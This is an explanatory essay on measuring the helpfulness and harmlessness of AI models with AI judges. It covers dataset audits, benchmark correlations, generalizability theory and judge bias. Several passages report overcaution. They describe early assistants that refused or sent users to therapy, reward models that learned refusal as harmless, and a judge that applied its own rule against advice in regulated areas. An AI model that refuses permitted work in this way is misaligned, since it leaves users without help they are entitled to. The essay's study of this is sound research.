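The idea that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict owes much to experiments by Bai and colleagues in 2022. Some of their early assistants recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this partly to their data. An assistant could easily learn to give the least harmful answer by refusing. Because crowdworkers always picked the more harmful response, the data rarely contained good replies to dangerous requests. A good reply might explain the danger and try to talk the user out of it, which would be both helpful and harmless.

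The conflict was also smaller in larger models. Giving the harmlessness data ten times as much weight in training reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest preference model and 1.5% in the largest.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, later audited the dataset. They read about 4,200 of the responses that it marks as the more harmless of a pair and sorted them into three groups:

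| Response marked as more harmless | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, repetition or a failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

A reward model trained on these pairs can learn that failing to answer is harmless, which would make its harmlessness scores correlate negatively with helpfulness. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers often present this as an inevitable trade-off, when it arises partly because they never defined harmlessness.

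In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the same dataset. Models trained only on the harmlessness data scored the correct refusal higher in 98.7% of one set of comparisons. When the request sounded dangerous but deserved an answer, they scored the answer higher in 5.8% of comparisons.

On ordinary helpfulness comparisons from AlpacaEval, the helpfulness-only models were right 96% of the time and the harmlessness-only models 16%. On one set of trick comparisons, in which the worse answer looks better, the figures were 23% and 74%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model harder to deceive. But the two accuracies add up to roughly 100% in both cases, as they also would if the models had learned a single preference, such as one for full and eager answers, and applied it in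 opposite directions. In that case, the dataset contains something closer to one trait than two.

In other datasets, people label both traits on the same answers. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defined helpfulness as the quality, clarity and relevance of an answer, regardless of harm. By this definition, accurate instructions for making methamphetamine are very helpful and extremely harmful. A reward model trained on the dataset's helpfulness rankings gave similar scores to safe and unsafe answers, so the two traits were roughly uncorrelated.

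That result applies to single answers from one small model, and every prompt came from attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The labels were also noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Annotators agreed on 82% of safe-or-unsafe labels but only 62% of helpfulness preferences and 61% of harmlessness preferences.

*Safe RLHF* (2023), from a sister project, describes the two aims as often conflicting, whereas BeaverTails describes the traits as independent. Both can be true because, under these definitions, an answer's helpfulness doesn't determine its harmlessness, yet no answer to the methamphetamine request can do well on both.

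For a successor dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, plus a single preference for which annotators weighed the two traits themselves. They trained three models on each kind of data. With separate preferences, the trained version of one model, Alpaca2, beat the original 87.4% of the time on helpfulness and 94.0% on harmlessness. With the single preference, the figures were 84.3% and 88.6%. The training algorithms also differed, so the labels alone may not explain the gap. But training improved both traits in every case, so a comparison that mixed trained and untrained systems would probably show a positive correlation between the traits.

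### How requests and refusals set the sign

The correlation across systems also depends on which requests the evaluator uses, and evaluators sometimes use partly different requests for each trait. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) drew 300 prompts for each trait from PKU-SafeRLHF. The other 600 for harmlessness came from collections of harmful questions and toxic chats, and the other 600 for helpfulness came from more general collections. Any difference between the two scores then partly reflects the different requests.

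Even when one set of requests serves for both traits, its composition matters, and so does the scoring of refusals. Suppose a share h of the requests is dangerous, and a system refuses a share a of the dangerous requests and a share b of the benign ones. It answers all the others well. Harmlessness is a, the share of dangerous requests refused. Helpfulness can have either of two definitions:

- If refusing a dangerous request is unhelpful, as in BeaverTails, helpfulness = (1 − h)(1 − b) + h(1 − a).
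- If refusing a dangerous request is the helpful thing to do, helpfulness = (1 − h)(1 − b) + h · a.

The second definition is closer to Askell and colleagues' definition, which includes redirecting ill-informed requests. The table applies both definitions to three invented systems. The permissive system refuses 20% of dangerous requests and no benign ones, the moderate system refuses 60% and 10%, and the cautious system refuses 100% and 30%.

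| System | Harmlessness | Helpfulness: refusals unhelpful, half of requests dangerous | Helpfulness: refusals helpful, half dangerous | Helpfulness: refusals helpful, a tenth dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Moderate | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Cautious | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| **Correlation with harmlessness** | | −1.00 | +0.99 | −0.96 |

Each system behaves the same way in every column, but changing the definition of helpfulness turns a perfect trade-off into near-perfect agreement, and then changing the mix of requests restores the trade-off. Under the second definition, the cautious system gains 0.8h over the permissive one by refusing more dangerous requests and loses 0.3(1 − h) by refusing more benign ones, so it looks more helpful whenever more than about 27% of requests are dangerous.

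No judge made an error in this example, so none of these changes is method variance in the usual sense. An evaluator who reports a correlation between the two traits also needs to report the mix of requests and how refusals were treated.

### A trade-off that looks like independence

A judge's biases can completely hide a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose the two traits correlate at −0.6 in the systems being tested, and each trait accounts for 40% of the variance in its own score. The traits then contribute 0.40 × (−0.6) = −0.24 to the correlation between the judge's two scores. If one bias, such as a tendency to score polished prose higher on both traits, accounts for another 24% of the variance in each score, it contributes +0.24, and the observed correlation is −0.24 + 0.24 = 0.

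Among these systems, one that is a standard deviation above average in helpfulness is, on average, 0.6 standard deviations below average in harmlessness. But an evaluator who expects distinct traits to give unrelated scores would see perfect discriminant validity. The scores would also pass Campbell and Fiske's third criterion, as in the earlier trade-off example. A developer who trusted these results would be badly misled about how the two traits are related.

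A second judge reveals the trade-off only if it doesn't have the same habit:

| | Second judge has its own habit | Second judge has the same habit |
|---|---|---|
| Different traits, same judge | 0 | 0 |
| Same trait, different judges | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Different traits, different judges | −0.24 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, adding the second judge makes the false conclusion look stronger, because the scores converge at 0.64 and every correlation between different traits is zero. Even with independent judges, an evaluator would need about 134 systems for an 80% chance of showing that the −0.24 correlation differs from zero.

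Cancellation this exact is unlikely, but partial cancellation can make a trade-off look much weaker than it is. This is one reason to define the traits first. A definition, together with the mix of requests, gives the evaluator some idea of what the correlation should be, and a correlation of zero is suspicious if the definition implies a trade-off. Wallach and colleagues make a similar point about demeaning text and hostile text, which overlap but differ, so it would be a warning sign if their scores were too similar or too different.

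### What safety benchmarks have in common

Several of the same researchers have since tested how consistently benchmarks use their concepts. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or were too sensitive to output format. They grouped the rest by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, and correlated the benchmarks' rankings of the models.

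Capability benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Among those for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Because the designers of the safety benchmarks may have set out to measure different things, Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made.

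Models that did well on refusal benchmarks had a strong tendency to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise refusing harmless requests. Desai and colleagues also found that, of all the pairs of concepts, this one most needed separate abilities to predict results on single test items. However, their one-ability model can't represent an inverse relation, so this result may reflect a single trait, caution, that one set of benchmarks rewards and the other penalises.

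The method of scoring mattered as well. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues predicted how strongly each pair would correlate from whether the two had the same concept and the same format:

| How formats are grouped | Effect of same format | Effect of same concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, exact match or AI judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| AI judge or anything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

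Whether an AI judge scored both benchmarks was therefore more informative than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. This pattern would be expected if AI judges introduced method variance, but the judges may not be the only cause. Judge-scored benchmarks ask for free answers, and models may behave differently when they write an answer than when they choose one from a list. Format and concept also seem to overlap in this set, since the effect of concept disappeared when the formats were grouped differently.

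Some benchmarks may measure the wrong concept. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym. Who is strong?" The right response is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might say John, but so might one that reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

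Valid tests of the same concept can also correlate weakly. Desai and colleagues compare some concepts to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs of health that need not correlate. Harmlessness may be a similar concept. A system that never insults anyone may still explain how to make a weapon. If harmlessness is defined as the sum of how a system does on such behaviors, a weak correlation between an insult test and a weapons test is not evidence against either test.

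### Safety or capability

If a benchmark doesn't define safety carefully, its scores may partly reflect general capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues examined this for four benchmarks of agent safety, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025.

On R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and decides which are unsafe. The main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets 2π/(1 + π). With π = 0.527, that is 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

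Whether R-Judge seems to measure capability depends on how the evaluator summarises the same verdicts. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated at +0.71 with balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records. They correlated at only +0.16 with specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe.

AgentHarm, another of the four, gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each they complete. Wang and colleagues used one minus this figure as the safety score, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails can score as well as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models on a test of graduate-level science, had the highest safety score, 0.89. This scoring may be fair if harmlessness means not causing harm, but if it means declining to cause harm, any part of the score that comes from incompetence is method variance.

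Small samples can create an apparent trade-off. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across 18. When seven models were drawn at random from those 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation, positive or negative, of at least 0.5 in size.

The clearest agreement was between two tests that define safety similarly, as both score compliance with harmful requests. After adjusting for knowledge, safety on AgentHarm correlated at +0.72 with safety on a separate test of harmful prompts. The interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97), but the definition-first view would predict this result.

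### A definition still needs a test

Someone who accepts this view can still object that a definition doesn't make the scores valid. Wallach and colleagues agree, and they want evaluators to check both the definition and the instrument in seven ways, including testing for convergent and discriminant validity and whether the scores predict related outcomes.

The contradiction-judge case shows why such checks are necessary. Rodrigues defined assertion clearly and checked that the score could detect asserted errors. Planting wrong information in the agents' instructions raised the score by 0.12. Two Claude judges were then used in 40 new trials per condition. The effect of sharing on wrong assertions was −0.051 when both judges had to agree that an output asserted a value, and +0.016 when one judge was enough. The definition stayed the same, so the difference came from the method. GPT-4o often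 overrated empty promises of harmful help even when its prompt spelled out what counts as harmful.

People can also use the definition-first argument to excuse a low correlation, by claiming that the judges had different definitions. Researchers can test this claim by having each judge score the same answers under each definition. If definitions are the cause, judges should agree when they use the same one and agree less when they don't.

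The data from Rodrigues allow part of this comparison. The original judge had counted mentions. When the three new judges also counted mentions, their κ with the original judge was between 0.65 and 0.72. When they counted assertions instead, κ fell to between 0.36 and 0.41, although they still agreed with one another. Most of their disagreement with the original judge therefore came from the difference in definition.

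The evaluator could write two helpfulness prompts, one that counts refusing a dangerous request as helpful and one that counts it as unhelpful, and give both to every judge. If the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness scores changes sign with the prompt but not with the judge, the difference in definitions is the cause. If the correlation changes with the judge under the same prompt, a better definition alone won't fix the scores.

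## How much of a score belongs to the judge

If scores change with the judge even when the definition stays the same, an evaluator needs to know how large the change is and whether it alters the comparison between systems. Evaluators can find out using generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It estimates the size of each source of variation separately, whereas classical test theory puts everything except the "true" score into one error term.

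*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies generalizability theory to a Chinese exam. Thirty students each did four writing tasks, and two human examiners and seven AI models scored all 120 texts. The students are the object of measurement, because the researchers want to measure differences between them. Tasks and raters are facets, conditions that could have been different. A generalizability study (G study) estimates how much variance comes from each facet and each combination of facets. A decision study (D study) uses those estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with, say, more tasks and fewer raters.

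When judges grade AI systems, the systems take the place of the students, and prompts and judges are the facets. Every judge scores every system's answers to the same prompts, and each score is a sum:

score = average + system + prompt + judge + system×prompt + system×judge + prompt×judge + remainder

Every term after the average is a deviation from it, and each term's variance is called a variance component. A term with a × is an interaction, the effect of a combination beyond the separate effects of its parts. The judge term is the judge's severity. The system×judge term is positive if a judge scores a system higher than expected from the judge's severity and the system's general quality, perhaps because that judge gives higher scores to the system's style. The remainder combines the three-way interaction with random variation, and an evaluator must run each judge more than once to separate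 them.

### Constant offsets and interactions

Suppose three judges give three systems these average scores:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| System B | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| System C | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Judge 2 gives every system 2 points less than judge 1 does. This constant offset leaves the ranking and the gaps between systems unchanged. Judge 3 is as severe as judge 1, with the same average of 6, but ranks system B first. An evaluator who compared only the judges' averages would think judges 1 and 3 were interchangeable.

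When one judge grades two systems on the same prompts, subtracting one score from the other cancels the judge term but not the system×judge terms, which differ between the systems. If different judges grade the two systems, the difference between their judge terms remains too. For example, if judge 1 scores both systems 2 points higher than judge 2 does, system A under judge 1 can beat system B under judge 2 by 3 points, although either judge alone would put the gap at 1. Psychometricians therefore distinguish relative error, which affects comparisons between systems that the same judges graded, from absolute error, which also includes the judge term.

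An interaction can leave the ranking unchanged. For example, a judge that scored the systems 6.5, 6 and 5.5 would keep judge 1's order but halve the gaps between scores.

### Why more prompts don't help

Averaging over several prompts or judges divides each variance component by the number of things averaged. With p prompts and j judges, all grading every system once, the relative error variance is

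error = (system×prompt)/p + (system×judge)/j + remainder/(p · j)

where each name now stands for the variance of that term. The generalizability coefficient, which is the reliability of the comparison between systems, is

coefficient = system / (system + error)

By convention, 0.80 is good enough for most purposes. As the number of prompts grows, the system×prompt and remainder parts shrink towards zero, but the system×judge part doesn't, because it isn't divided by p. A judge that favours a system's style favours it on every prompt, so adding prompts can't average the preference away. With one judge and unlimited prompts, the coefficient therefore reaches a ceiling:

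ceiling = system / (system + system×judge)

If the system variance is 0.30 and the interaction variance is 0.20, the coefficient with one judge has a ceiling of 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. A second judge halves the interaction term and raises the ceiling to 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, and four judges raise it to 0.30/0.35 = 0.86. The table shows how quickly the coefficient approaches these limits if the system×prompt variance is 0.60 and the remaining variance is 0.90.

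| Prompts | One judge | Two judges | Four judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Four judges with 10 prompts make only 40 judgments per system, but they reach 0.69, which one judge can't reach with any number of prompts.

The single-judge ceiling also roughly equals the correlation to expect between two judges' scores for the systems, once each judge has graded enough prompts to remove the noise. In the earlier worked matrix, where trait and method each supplied 40% of the variance, the ceiling would be 0.40/(0.40 + 0.40) = 0.50. But the system variance is whatever the judges agree on, which includes any bias they all share as well as the trait.

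### Measured ceilings

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated the components from about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models, each set up in three ways). Nine judges each scored every answer three times for overall quality, on a scale from 0 to 5. The prompts came from three public benchmarks, plus others that Anand chose because systems scored very differently on them.

Three of the nine judges were included to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a duplicate of another judge accessed through a different provider. Anand treats the remaining six, all current models from two families, as the main panel.

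| Prompts | Ceiling with nine judges | Ceiling with six current judges | Judges needed for 0.80, nine-judge estimate | Judges needed for 0.80, six-judge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Anand's selected set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 prompts and three runs per judge. A single judge can't reach 0.80 on any of these sets if the evaluator would accept any of the nine judges, but can on three of the four if only the six current models are acceptable. The estimates are uncertain, and the 95% interval for MT-Bench with six judges runs from 0.68 to 0.87.

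The grading instructions mattered about as much as the choice of judges. Anand first used the same general instructions everywhere, then regraded MT-Bench answers with that benchmark's own instructions, its 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same systems, prompts and eight judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3.

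The components also show how large a difference between two systems must be for an evaluator to detect it. With one judge and MT-Bench's full 80 prompts, the smallest detectable difference was 0.54 points on the five-point scale. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, all smaller than this, with a median of 0.17 points on the same scale. Using MT-Bench's own instructions would lower the threshold only slightly (with 30 prompts, it fell from 0.61 to 0.56).

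A higher coefficient doesn't guarantee a better match with people. On news summaries that experts had rated, moving from one judge and 10 prompts to nine judges and 50 prompts raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with the experts only from 0.60 to 0.71. Some of the system variance also may not reflect quality. On the public benchmarks, answer length explained 13% to 17% of it, though longer answers may sometimes deserve their higher scores.

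Human raters also have ceilings. On the same summaries, the ratio of interaction variance to system variance was 0.34 for experts, 0.67 for crowdworkers and between 0.07 and 0.13 for AI judges. These ratios imply single-rater ceilings of about 0.75 for an expert, 0.60 for a crowdworker and 0.88 to 0.93 for an AI judge. Replacing the AI judge with one expert would therefore have made the ranking of systems less repeatable, regardless of any effect on validity.

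### Comparing answers in pairs

The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, almost 1, when judges chose between two answers instead of scoring one. Anand had four judges compare each of 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts and in both orders. Only 11 systems had complete data, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.934 to 1.000, but even its lower end is above every ceiling for separate scores. Without the oldest models, which are easy to tell apart, the ceilings were 0.954 and 0.974 for the two orders.

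A likely reason is that a preference does not depend on how severe a judge is or how it uses the scale. Two judges may disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 and still agree that it is better than the baseline.

However, pairwise comparison introduces position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. This bias varied by system, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so showing every system in the same position wouldn't make the comparison fair. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of win rates was 7.0 points, less than the average effect of position. Running both orders and averaging the results balances this effect.

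A small study can still be imprecise when the ceiling is high. With one judge and 30 prompts in both orders, the smallest detectable difference between two systems' win rates was 19.1 points. With 500 prompts it was 10.1 points, so more prompts do help here.

### Rotating the judges

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 MT-Bench questions and then grade all the answers, including their own. They report that differences between judges account for more than 94% of the variance in a benchmark score when one judge grades one answer per question.

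This figure is narrower than it sounds. The researchers took each system separately and calculated how much its average score would vary with a different judge, different questions or a different answer to each question. Differences between systems aren't part of the total. They also estimated each judge's offset separately for each system, so the 94% includes both the constant offset and the system×judge interaction. Their table of average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, allows the two to be separated:

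| System graded | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

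Claude's average as a judge is 0.43 below the overall average, and Qwen's average as a system is 7.13. Without an interaction, Claude would give Qwen 7.13 − 0.43 = 6.70. It gave 5.99, so the interaction is −0.71. The same calculation for every pair of judge and system gives variances of about 0.44 for systems, 0.34 for constant offsets and 0.33 for the interaction. The constant offsets are about half of the variance due to judges, and they would cancel in a comparison of systems scored by the same judge. The ceiling for one judge is then 0.44/(0.44 + 0.33) = 0.57.

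Much of the interaction comes from Qwen as a judge. It gave all five systems nearly the same score and put its own answers in a tie for first place, although the panel as a whole ranked those answers last. Without Qwen as a judge, the ceiling rises to 0.77. Both figures are rough because there are only five systems, but the rise resembles the one Anand found after removing weak and outdated judges.

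As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges. The first answer goes to judge 1, the next to judge 2, and so on, until every judge has graded an equal share of each system's answers. This takes no more judgments than using a single judge. They compared rotation with three other ways of using five judgments per question, and counted how often each method put a different system first than the full panel did when every judge graded every answer.

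| Use of five judgments per question | Different system in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge, picked at random, grades five answers | 51% |
| A judge picked at random for each of five answers | 33% |
| All five judges grade the same answer | 27% |
| Five answers, one for each judge in rotation | 20% |

Rotation does better than having all five judges grade one answer because it also averages over five different answers from the system. With 50 judgments per question, rotation produced a different winner only 0.2% of the time. A single judge still did so about half the time, because adding judgments from the same judge improves reliability only up to a limit.

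The evaluator has to shuffle the questions first, or one judge might receive all the mathematics questions. Rotation also reproduces only the panel's average opinion. It balances the offsets and interactions of these five judges, but if they represent a wider pool, a fifth of the interaction variance remains.

The benefit of using several judges depends on the benchmark. On MindEval, which tests mental health support, a single judge chose a different winner from the panel 20% of the time, while all three ways of using several judges agreed with the panel every time. Judges' offsets also differ between benchmarks. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but scored below the panel's average on MindEval.

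### An audit of essay marking

Sunkavalli set the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, which is rare in studies of AI judges. The judges marked student essays, so the results describe how they behave as raters but don't measure helpfulness or harmlessness.

The 12 AI judges differed in average severity by up to 219 points out of 1,000, which their similar correlations with human marks concealed. By comparison, two trained people marking English essays differed in average severity by 1% of the scale or less. After allowing for the larger number of AI judges, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among them as among trained raters.

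The essays are the object of measurement. Differences between essays on the same topic made up 56.7% of the variance, differences in judges' severity 16.7%, and the judge×essay interaction 14.3%. If the aim is to rank essays on one topic, and the judge marks each one enough times to remove random error, the coefficient is 56.7/(56.7 + 14.3) = 0.80. If the aim is the mark itself, severity also counts as error, and the coefficient falls to 0.64.

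Amazon's Nova Lite marked so severely that, with a pass mark of 600, it wrongly failed 56% of all essays, meaning that they had passed under the human marks. Sunkavalli then corrected its average severity using 100 essays with human marks. Wrongful fails dropped to 10% of essays, but 16% now passed wrongly. Subtracting an offset can't correct a judge's disagreements with the human marks on particular essays.

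Severity also changed when providers updated their models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. All five version changes in the study shifted severity by more than chance would explain. Agreement with the human marks also changed in four of the five, though Sunkavalli had predicted it would stay the same. A developer who grades this year's assistant with a newer judge than last year's could therefore mistake a change in the judge for a change in the assistant. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions would usually reveal four of the five severity shifts, but detecting the smallest, of 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

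The result for halo reversed during the study. In the planned comparison, halo averaged 0.264 for AI judges on Brazilian essays and 0.148 for trained people on English ones. Sunkavalli had required a gap of more than 0.10, and the actual gap was 0.116. But the essays, languages and marking schemes all differed between the two groups.

In the second comparison, which used the same essays, no AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on one set of English essays and 0.37 on the other, below both human raters each time. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and admits that this comparison might never have happened if the first had favoured the judges.

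### Scores for harmlessness

The evidence on harmlessness is less complete, because few studies have crossed systems, judges and instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the judge fixed and varied the instructions. Six systems answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers with 12 sets of instructions. All 12 defined harm the same way, but they differed in whether they asked the judge to check each claim separately or give one overall verdict, and in whether they gave it the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

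The judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, a range of 24.2 percentage points. Rewording alone, with the structure and role unchanged, moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points.

The variance in Zhang's table of harmful rates can be split in the same way as that of the MT-Bench scores, with the instructions in place of the judges. About 72% of the variance is between systems, 15% is a constant effect of the instructions, and 12% is an interaction between system and instructions, so the ceiling for a single set of instructions is about 0.85. Rankings were also stable, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.89. DeepSeek V3 always had the highest rate, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places depending on the wording.

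Most of the change in the harmful rate came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text. These make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, while no other category's moved by more than 5.4. A benchmark without them would probably be much less sensitive to wording. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the study which instructions gave the most accurate rate.

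In a smaller experiment with other judges, GLM-5 labeled 14.2% of answers harmful, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. But each judge used different instructions. In the main experiment, Sonnet averaged 17.0% with the four sets of instructions that GLM-5 used, so GLM-5 may not be stricter than Sonnet.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) varied the judges instead and asked about both traits. Six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe and whether it was helpful. The table shows their agreement in English, measured by Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance like κ. Raw agreement is in brackets.

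| Requests | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Advice or decisions in regulated areas, such as credit and hiring | −0.04 (74%) | 0.19 (90%) |
| Violence, self-harm and crime | 0.60 (92%) | 0.78 (90%) |

The two figures for helpfulness have the same raw agreement but very different values of α. Nearly every piece of advice counted as helpful, so the judges would have agreed most of the time by chance. The judges disagreed about safety partly because they defined it differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that an AI model shouldn't give advice in regulated areas, a rule the other judges didn't apply.

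Every response came from one system, GPT-4o mini, so the study can't show whether the disagreement would change a ranking of systems. If Haiku were equally strict with all systems, its strictness wouldn't affect their ranking. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also don't report how each judge's safety and helpfulness verdicts correlate, which an evaluator would need to check for a halo effect.

### Why the percentages can't be compared

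In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed a different safety benchmark, AILuminate, and the results seem to contradict Zhang. Three judges decided whether 141 answers from four systems were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and the judge×answer interaction for 16.7%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5%.

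The two results are compatible. Messing also found that 12.4% of the variance came from an interaction between wording and judge, meaning that a new wording made some judges stricter and others more lenient. Zhang's main experiment used only one judge, so it can't separate this interaction from the general effect of wording. The effect Zhang measured may be partly or wholly specific to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

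The percentages in these studies are also shares of different totals:

| Study | Variance being divided | Judges | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One system's average over 80 questions | 5 | Judge, over 94% |
| Messing | Average safety score over 141 answers | 3 | Judge, 43.8% |
| Sunkavalli | Single essay marks | 12 | Judge's severity, 16.7% |
| Anand | Single scores on MT-Bench | 9 | System, 4.5% |

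The judges' share of the total variance can change greatly even when their own variance stays the same. For Llama 3.3 70B's answers to MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues estimate variances of 0.88 for questions, 0.24 for repeated answers, 0.50 for judges and 1.13 for the residual. Judges therefore account for 18% of the variance of a single score. Averaging over 80 questions divides every component except the judges' by 80, which raises the judges' share to 95%.

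The object of measurement matters in the same way. Anand's ceiling of 0.600 on MT-Bench treats each of a model's three setups as a separate system. When the models are the object, the ceiling falls to 0.404, because more than half of the system variance came from differences between setups of the same model. The ceiling also depends on the protocol and the pool of judges. In Anand's results, it rises to 0.986 with pairwise comparison, and to 0.798 with six judges instead of nine.

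Some studies don't separate the judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small GPT models score the same answers 50 times and attributed 44.7% of the variance to random variation between runs. But the reliability figures for the two judges imply error shares of about 23% and 42%. The 44.7% figure is higher than both, possibly because it includes a difference in severity between the judges.

The judge's share of the variance can also be the largest in a study and still be small in absolute terms. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten judge models with three levels of detail in the instructions and four rating scales. The choice of model was the largest source of variance. Yet the judges' average toxicity ratings differed from people's by only 0.16 points on a 1-to-7 scale, averaged over all combinations. An offset that size hardly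 matters if the systems being graded differ by 2 points, but if they differ by 0.1, it could decide which of them passes a fixed threshold.

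## Whether several AI judges count as several methods

The ceilings in Anand's study count whatever the judges agree on as a real difference between systems, and Campbell and Fiske's test of convergence likewise treats agreement between methods as evidence about the trait. This inference is safe when the methods make different errors, as a questionnaire and a classmate's opinion usually do. AI judges may make the same errors, because developers train them on much of the same text and with similar feedback.

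Some models are even trained on labels from other models. Rao and Callison-Burch compared AI judges with classifiers, one of which is a fine-tuned Qwen model. The code from that classifier's developer used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to label part of the training data. One of the judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, is from the same model family as Sol.

### What a shared habit does to agreement

In the earlier worked matrix, each score was 40% trait, 40% method and 20% random error, and the habits of different methods were unrelated. Suppose instead that the two AI judges' habits correlate at 0.5, perhaps because both like confident prose. Their scores for the same trait then correlate at

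0.40 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60

The correlation was 0.40 before, and neither judge has become better at measuring the trait. If the human panel's habits are unrelated to the judges', its correlation with each judge stays at 0.40. The gap of 0.20 is the shared method variance if people and judges measure the trait equally well.

Adding judges removes only part of the problem. In the average of k such judges, the trait still contributes 0.40 and the common half of their habits still contributes 0.20. Only the judge-specific half of the habits and the random error, which together make up the other 0.40, shrink:

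trait share of the average = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.40/k)

| Judges averaged | Trait share | Correlation with another panel of the same kind and size | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

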